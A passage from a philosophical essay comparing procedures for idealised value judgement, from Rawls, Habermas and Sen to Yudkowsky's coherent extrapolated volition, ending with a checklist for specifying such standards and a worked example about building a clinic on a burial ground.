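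Williams also objects to the way the parties compare societies. The parties don't know their own tastes, so Rawls gives them a list of *primary goods*: liberty and opportunity, income and wealth, and the bases of self-respect. People are supposed to want these if they want anything. Williams replies that if we asked only what people need to pursue anything at all, we would probably list only liberty. A monk may have little use for income. The parties also know enough about societies in general to realise that money matters more in some than in others.

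The parties could in principle do without the list by asking how satisfied they would be in each position. But Rawls didn't want them to accept slavery merely because they would be content with it if they were slaves. Williams agrees with Rawls about this, but thinks Rawls's conviction comes from an ethical view of what a person is, which the theory of rational choice expresses poorly. Rawls moved towards saying so himself in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he presented his theory as working out ideas already present in the public culture of democracies, above all the idea of citizens as free and equal.

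This is a reasonable basis for an argument between citizens who accept that idea. It also shows where the theory gets its content. If Williams is right, parties who relied only on what everybody needs would know that they wanted liberty and little else, which isn't enough to choose an economic system. The full list lets them choose one, but someone who believes that society exists to save souls can reject the list without making any mistake about social science.

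### Agreement in discussion

Habermas criticised Rawls for setting up a choice that each person could make alone. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he proposed that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a *practical discourse*, a reasoned discussion of what to do. They must all be able to accept the effects on everyone's interests if people generally followed the norm, and prefer these to the effects of the known alternatives. Anyone able to speak may take part, make or question any claim, and express their own wishes and needs, and nobody may use force or pressure to stop them.

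The inputs are people's own accounts of what they need and why, which they can revise as they listen to each other. Agreement has to be unanimous, so many mildly pleased bigots can't outweigh one victim, as they can under the World Agent standard. But unanimity may be hard to get if the villagers refuse to leave their valley for a reservoir and the townspeople refuse to go without water. Habermas thought that when people can't find an interest they all share, they should look for a fair compromise. He also separated moral norms from questions about the good life, on which he didn't expect everyone to agree. His theory therefore leaves the scholar and the politician to decide for themselves, which is a fault only if we wanted a general theory of value.

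Critics can object that the rules of discussion already express an egalitarian outlook. Habermas answered that anyone who argues seriously has accepted those rules. If Ben says he convinced Anna by forbidding her to reply, he has misunderstood what it means to convince someone. Habermas's argument resembles the constitutivists' attempt to find norms nobody can avoid, but it starts from arguing rather than acting.

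Ben's mistake shows that there are norms of argument, but not that those norms apply to everything else people do together. A landowner might discuss the harvest with his tenants as equals, because he wants to know whether it will fail, and then set the rent without asking them. He treats them as equally good sources of information, but doesn't think he needs their consent. Habermas replied to sceptics of this kind that nobody can withdraw from communication altogether and stay sane. That may be true, but the landowner hasn't withdrawn. He also gives orders and strikes bargains, and Habermas needs a further argument to show that the rules for exchanging reasons should govern those activities too.

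Infants, animals and future generations raise a separate difficulty because they can't speak for themselves. They would need advocates, and whoever appoints the advocates has to decide before the discussion begins how much each group's interests count.

### Closed and open impartiality

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen draws a distinction that bears on all these procedures. Impartiality is *closed* if it considers only the members of one fixed group, which he calls the focal group. It is *open* if it also brings in the judgements of people outside. Sen introduced these terms in a 2002 paper and took them up again in *Closed and Open Impartiality* (2009), a chapter of his book *The Idea of Justice*. His main example of the closed kind is Rawls's original position, and he finds the open kind in Adam Smith's impartial spectator. He thinks that closed impartiality has these weaknesses:

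- *Procedural parochialism.* The procedure can correct a prejudice that only some members hold, but not one that the whole group shares.
- *Exclusionary neglect.* The group's decisions may affect outsiders whose interests it never considered, such as villagers across the border whose valley a new reservoir would flood.
- *Inclusionary incoherence.* Some decisions, for instance about population policy, change who belongs to the group, so it isn't clear whose agreement the decision needs.

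Sen illustrates the first weakness with Smith's discussion of the killing of newborns in ancient Greece. Custom had made the practice so familiar that even philosophers excused it. A veil of ignorance would not have helped much, because an Athenian who didn't know whether he was rich or poor could still have thought that abandoning an unwanted baby was normal. If only citizens were choosing, he also wouldn't have worried that he might turn out to be the baby. Smith wanted people to look at their own conduct from a distance, and Sen takes this to include asking how it would look to someone with different customs.

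Sen may be unfair to Rawls. Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. Wide reflective equilibrium may provide some of that room, since the rival principles people consider in it can come from abroad. Others accuse Sen of misreading Smith. *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account* agrees that Sen's reading is somewhat unfaithful, but partly defends how he uses it.

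For the charge of parochialism, it matters more whether consulting outsiders can correct our prejudices. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, thinks it can. The people who shape our consciences include outsiders, so the process that gives us our prejudices can also help us lose them. Fraser (2014), in *Distant voices*, is more doubtful. He questions whether people can do what Smith's impartial spectator requires, and whether the spectator would be effective against real problems like infanticide.

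Suppose a visitor tells the Athenians that people in her country raise all their children and don't go hungry. If the Athenians believed that abandoning babies was a sad necessity, she has given them a reason to stop that they themselves can recognise. She has done more than widen the group, because her evidence would have been just as good if an Athenian had discovered it.

But the next visitor may come from Sparta, where, according to Plutarch, the elders had weak babies killed. He will see nothing wrong with the Athenian practice and may think it too lenient. Sen doesn't ask people to accept every distant view, only to examine it. So the Athenians have to decide which visitor has the better argument, and they can only do this with standards they already have. If a theorist counted the visitors' votes instead, the verdict would depend on how many came from each place. Even if every human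 were consulted, humans would still be judging their own treatment of other animals.

Consulting outsiders therefore removes the kind of parochialism that depends on ignorance, including ignorance of how other people live. But two peoples can know all about each other's lives and still value different things, and their disagreement doesn't show that either is mistaken. Sen can accept this more easily than Rawls, because he wants to compare injustices rather than describe a perfectly just society. He is content with an incomplete ranking if people with different outlooks can agree on parts of it. For example, they may all judge that a famine is worse than a tax on bread but never agree about the best tax.

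### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, made the most ambitious proposal for combining outlooks. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what goal programmers should give a machine powerful enough to shape humanity's future. He didn't want the programmers to impose their own values, or to give other people a reason to fight over whose values the machine would have. He also thought it unsafe to have the machine simply do what people now ask for. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) explains, people's current wishes may be confused, biased, ignorant or self-destructive.

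*Extrapolation* starts from everybody's present minds and predicts what each person would want after certain improvements. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not realising that the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help him would give him box B. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had developed further in each other's company.

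The *coherence* condition lets the machine act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, the machine can predict those wishes with some confidence, and few people are strongly opposed. Yudkowsky wanted stopping the machine to require less agreement than making it act. If 95 people in 100 would want a cure for malaria and the rest wouldn't mind, the machine can act. If 60 would want everyone to follow one religion and 40 would hate that, their wishes conflict and the machine should not act.

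A particular outlook can enter through the choice of improvements, as it did for the woman from the closed sect, or through the threshold for agreement. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) observes more generally that different methods of combining values are likely to favour different people. Leaving things alone when people disagree isn't neutral either. If slaves would want to be free and enough of their owners would still object after extrapolation, doing nothing helps the owners.

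Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the view, which they find in Yudkowsky's proposal, that people share a deep objective everyone's better self would endorse and that all disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding. They think societies contain disagreements that argument can't resolve, and that people live together anyway because they have ways of settling conflicts. Trying to align everyone may do harm, since one group could end up imposing its values on the rest. *Positive Alignment* similarly declines to assume that ideas of human flourishing lead to one coherent endpoint.

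This objection works against anyone who expects complete agreement, but the coherence condition exists because people may not agree. Sarma (2017) had already said, in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that the proposal requires only outcomes that everyone finds satisfactory. Two people who each want an apple don't need to agree about anything if there are two apples, so a machine with enough resources could let groups live by different values. That would suit the scholar and the politician. It wouldn't satisfy someone who wants slavery abolished everywhere, because her wish is about how other people live, and more resources won't change that. If many extrapolated wishes are like hers, the machine will often have no coherent instruction to follow.

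Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that the proposal is "volitional all the way down". If the machine concluded that idealised people would approve of some well-meant deception, it would carry out the deception. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI systems to be competent, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no wish, however idealised, could override. Within those limits, the systems could treat different cultures differently. The paper argues that nearly any goal is easier to achieve in a society that has competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which it compares to Rawls's primary goods.

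The comparison is open to Williams's objection to Rawls. Almost everyone needs accurate beliefs, but a ruler whose power depends on a myth doesn't need honesty, and an official who lives on bribes does better without predictable laws. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that critics will call their limits a product of the Western Enlightenment. They reply that each limit can be checked against an external benchmark, as accuracy can be checked against the facts, whereas views about gender roles cannot. But a benchmark that shows whether a machine is being honest can't show that honesty should take priority when a lie would make a patient more likely to take her medicine. Kazeev and Phan also admit that relying on external benchmarks is a choice made within a tradition.

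## What must a specification contain?

We can't fairly call a standard empty or parochial until we know exactly what it is, and theorists often leave parts of it out. Railton doesn't specify the order in which the adviser learns things, and Firth doesn't explain what "otherwise normal" means. A critic can fill these gaps in whatever way makes the theory look worst, and a defender can fill them differently for each objection.

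Ben-Moshe lists three challenges that an ideal observer theory has to meet: why the observer's verdicts would motivate anyone, why this particular idealisation isn't ad hoc, and what governs our reflection on the standard itself. The list below is longer because it also covers what the theorist has to defend. No single author gives it. It collects the decisions that ideal observers, ideal advisers and their rivals have turned out to need. A specification should state:

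1. whose attitudes count, and which of their attitudes
2. what each correction is, and why it counts as a correction
3. where the idealised person's motives come from
4. the order of the steps, and when they stop
5. what follows if the results differ, either between people or between acceptable ways of carrying out the procedure
6. why the result has authority for actual people, who haven't been through the procedure
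7. for whom the verdicts claim to hold.

### Decisions that look like details

Coherent extrapolated volition starts from the wishes of everyone now alive. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains why it leaves out animals and the dead. It argues that if people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway, and that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that rival groups might accept without conflict. A reader commenting on the page lists other boundaries that people could argue for, such as every human who has ever lived or every creature whose wishes we could plausibly extrapolate, and doubts that any of them stands out. Avoiding conflict is a good reason to choose a boundary, but it doesn't show that a cow's pain matters only if humans would decide that it does.

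The reasons for a correction can come from the person or from the theorist. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man, Fred, who wants to kill Steve and says this is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would therefore ask what Fred would want if he hated Steve less. Fred's own beliefs support this correction. If he instead thought that hating an enemy was honourable, they wouldn't support it, and the theorist would have to explain what is wrong with hatred.

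The order of extrapolating and looking for agreement matters for groups, just as the order of steps matters for individuals. *CEV*, a blog post about Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that people differ less in their practical thinking than in their distant ideals. It suggests finding out what humanity coherently wants before extrapolating. Suppose Anna and Ben both want a clean well for their village, but on reflection she would want the village to become a hermitage and he would want it to become a city. We find that they agree on the well if we look for agreement first, but we may find no agreement if we extrapolate first.

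Yudkowsky hoped that people's extrapolated wishes could replace his procedure with a better one, but he accepted that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The programmers have to supply the first procedure, and he acknowledged that different satisfactory first procedures might lead to different final ones. So the programmers need to defend their choice even if they intend it to be temporary.

When results differ, the right response may depend on why. Yudkowsky distinguishes *spread*, where nobody can predict what a person would want, from *muddle*, where her wishes contradict each other. Someone is muddled about bananas if she would refuse one when offered and complain if she didn't get one. His third term, *distance*, is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. He thinks that if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously,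 for reasons we can't understand, this may be a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but not to fill our lives with them.

To explain why people might accept a procedure's authority, Arbital describes two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to find out. People with different values might similarly agree on a procedure before they know its result. But the electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, so the one who turns out to be wrong has a reason to change his mind. Arbital also imagines ancient Greeks who extrapolate their own wishes and are horrified that the result includes no glorious deaths in battle. On the constitutive reading, the theorist has to say whether their horror is a mistake or a sign that the procedure has gone wrong.

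A theory's verdicts can also differ in scope, with some meant to apply everywhere and others only in particular societies. Ben-Moshe reports that Adam Smith thought manners admired in Russia would seem rude at the French court, and that a nation's manners generally suit its situation. Ben-Moshe's spectator can accept this and still condemn slavery everywhere.

### What comes from the person and what comes from the procedure

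Once a theorist has made these decisions, we can ask which of them produced the verdict. Write the verdict as *F*(*s*, *p*), where *s* is the starting attitudes and *p* is the procedure, including the order of its steps and the verdict rule. Suppose the scholar and the politician go through three procedures, with these results:

- *p*₁ only corrects false beliefs. The scholar still prefers study and the politician still prefers politics.
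- *p*₂ also makes them calm and detached. Both prefer study.
- *p*₃ corrects false beliefs and makes them feel other people's troubles keenly. Both prefer politics.

Under *p*₁ the verdict depends on who is reflecting. Under *p*₂ it doesn't, but it would have been different under *p*₃, so the theorist settled the question by choosing *p*₂. The general argument has two cases:

If the verdict *F*(*s*, *p*) is the same for every coherent set of starting attitudes *s*, differences in those attitudes can't explain it. Its content then comes from *p*, which needs a defence. If the verdict differs between some coherent *s* and *s*′, *p* alone doesn't determine it, so some of its content comes from the starting attitudes.

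In the first case, some of the content can be hidden in the word "coherent". A theorist who gets everyone to agree by calling Caligula incoherent has put that content into her definition of coherence, and she has to defend it there.

This argument doesn't show that every standard is empty or parochial. In the first case, *p* might contain only requirements that nobody can reject without error, which is what constitutivists hope to find. But the theorist has to show that it does. Agreement among everyone who undergoes the procedure wouldn't show this, because a procedure that brainwashed them all into caring only about paperclips would also produce agreement.

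In the second case, the theorist has to explain what the verdict means for someone who starts from *s*′. This is easy if the standard covers only what is good for Anna, but if it covers what is good for everyone, the theorist needs a reason to prefer Anna's starting attitudes to other people's.

A critic who calls *p* parochial also has a burden of proof, and must identify a part of *p* that affects the verdict and that someone could reject without error. Pointing out that *p* has content and that somebody chose it is not enough.

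### Two tests

Two tests help to show how much a standard achieves:

- **The content test:** does the standard rank at least some contested options?
- **The stability test:** does its ranking survive a change of starting point within the scope it claims?

An option is contested if people still disagree about it when they know the relevant facts. Telling the man not to drink the petrol therefore doesn't count towards the content test, though it is good advice.

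A standard needs to pass both tests on the same question. One that never ranks anything passes the stability test only because it has no ranking to change. A standard that endorses whatever each person already thinks ranks many things, but it fails the stability test if it is meant to hold for everyone. A standard can also pass both tests on some questions but not on others. Ben-Moshe quotes Thomas Carson's observation that ideal observers might agree about only some moral issues, which would support a view between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism.

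Theorists can make the stability test easier to pass by narrowing a standard's scope. A standard that applies only to Anna as she is this afternoon is almost certain to pass. The scope therefore has to suit the question. For example, a theory of how nations should treat each other can't be about only one nation. Passing both tests isn't a complete defence of a standard, because the paperclip procedure passes them too.

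The table applies the list and the tests to four theories. "Not fixed" means the theory, as its author usually states it, leaves the matter open.

| | Firth's observer | Railton's adviser | Street's constructivism | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose attitudes, and which** | Any ideal observer's felt reactions | One person's wants for her actual self | One person's judgements about her reasons | The wishes of everyone now alive |
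| **Corrections, and why** | Full information, vividness, impartiality, consistency; we distrust judges who lack these | Full, vivid information and no errors; a reform of ordinary thinking about a person's good | True beliefs and fit with her other judgements; valuing something involves these | More knowledge, faster thought, growth as people wish; helping differs from obeying |
| **Source of motives** | A normal person's general concerns | Her existing wants | Her existing values | Everyone's existing wishes |
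| **Order and stopping point** | Not fixed; he already knows everything | Not fixed | Not fixed | Programmers choose a first procedure, which may replace itself |
| **If results differ** | No verdict | Between people, different goods; between ways of informing her, not fixed | Between people, different reasons; within one person, perhaps no answer | No action where wishes conflict |
| **Authority** | It reflects how people already assess judges | The advice develops from her own wants | The verdict follows from her own values | Everyone's wishes count |
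| **Claimed scope** | Everyone | The person advised | The person whose values they are | Everyone now alive, with effects on later generations |
| **Content test** | Passes where normal observers agree, but perhaps not on retribution | Passes on some choices, but may not rank whole lives | Passes unless her deepest values conflict | Unknown; passes only where wishes strongly agree |
| **Stability test** | Doubtful beyond beings with our sensibility | Easy, because the scope is one person | Easy, for the same reason | Unknown; a different population might wish differently |

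Railton and Street do better than Firth on the stability test mainly because they claim less. That doesn't make their theories better, since Firth was trying to explain how people from different societies can really disagree.

Coherent extrapolated volition is the hardest standard to assess, partly because its safeguards bring in more starting attitudes. Arbital considers what to do if 90% of people would, even after extrapolation, accept a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. It suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the machine tries again without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the second result is also rejected, the machine shuts down.

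This is a sensible precaution against building something terrible, but it means that a different group of contributors could get a different outcome from the same humanity. Arbital defends the second attempt on the grounds that people who think it is all right to act without regard for others can't complain when others exclude them. That may answer complaints from the would-be slave owners, but it doesn't justify giving the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

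### A burial ground

A standard for a single decision can fill in the whole list without claiming very much. Suppose a town needs a clinic, and the only suitable land it owns is a disused burial ground. Some residents want to move the graves and build there. Descendants of the people in the graves, many of whom live elsewhere, want the town to leave the place alone. The council could adopt this specification:

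1. *Attitudes.* It counts what adult residents and known descendants think about the graves and the clinic, but not their hopes of winning the building contract.
2. *Corrections.* Everyone learns where the graves are and how far patients now have to travel, because neither side wants to rely on a mistake about these things. Everyone also hears what the site means to those who disagree, because they all have to live with the decision.
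3. *Motives.* These are people's existing attachment to the dead and their existing wish for health care. Nobody has to become calmer, or more or less religious.
4. *Order and stopping point.* Half the meetings start with the descendants and half with the clinic's supporters, and people can return to views they have given up. As London and Mohseni recommend, the meetings end when another round would probably cost more than it would gain.
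5. *Differing results.* The council accepts a ranking only if nine in ten people in each group reach it, whichever side spoke first. Otherwise it leaves the graves alone and looks at the question again in five years.
6. *Authority.* The participants can trace the result to things they already cared about and information they had reason to want.
7. *Scope.* The verdict concerns this burial ground and these people. It doesn't say what the living owe the dead in general.

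Suppose the participants come to agree on how well each option does on respect for the dead and on health care, but not on how much each of these matters. If someone gives health care a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, an option's total for her is (1 − *w*) × respect + *w* × health care. Say the descendants give it a weight of 0.3 and the clinic's supporters 0.7.

| Option | Respect | Health care | Descendants' total | Supporters' total |
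|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every grave | 7 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Move every grave and build a large clinic | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Move six graves and build a small clinic | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Build on an empty half and repair the graves | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The last option is available only if a survey finds that half the site has no graves. It would then be best for the dead, because the town would repair neglected graves, and best for patients, because the clinic could open without waiting for the town to move any. London and Mohseni call such an option *dominating*. It is best whatever weight anyone gives to health care, so it also suits people who refuse to weigh the two values at all. London and Mohseni mention Kantian theories on which treating a rational agent as having a price violates that agent's dignity, and some descendants may feel the same way about their dead.

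If the survey finds graves everywhere, the standard still rules out the large clinic, because both groups prefer moving six graves to moving all of them. This verdict passes the content test because some residents wanted the large clinic and knew what it would involve. The ranking holds for anyone who gives health care less than three quarters of the weight. A resident who gives it 0.8 would still prefer the large clinic, by 6.0 to 5.8, so the verdict would fail if more than one in ten people in either group gave it that weight.

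The standard doesn't settle whether to move six graves or none, because the descendants narrowly prefer none. So the graves stay where they are for now. The council can defend this rule by saying that it can move a grave later but can't undo disturbing one. A father whose daughter needs the clinic this winter can reply that the harm to her from waiting may be permanent too.

People can also dispute who should take part. Suppose the dead belonged to a congregation that moved away long ago, and its present members regard them as their own, although few are related to them. The council's rule leaves most of these members out because it counts only family ties to the dead. The council could invite them, but it would need a reason to include them and not, for example, the patients in the next town who would also use the clinic. Someone who thinks the dead have claims of their own will say the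 council is consulting the wrong people, however many it invites.
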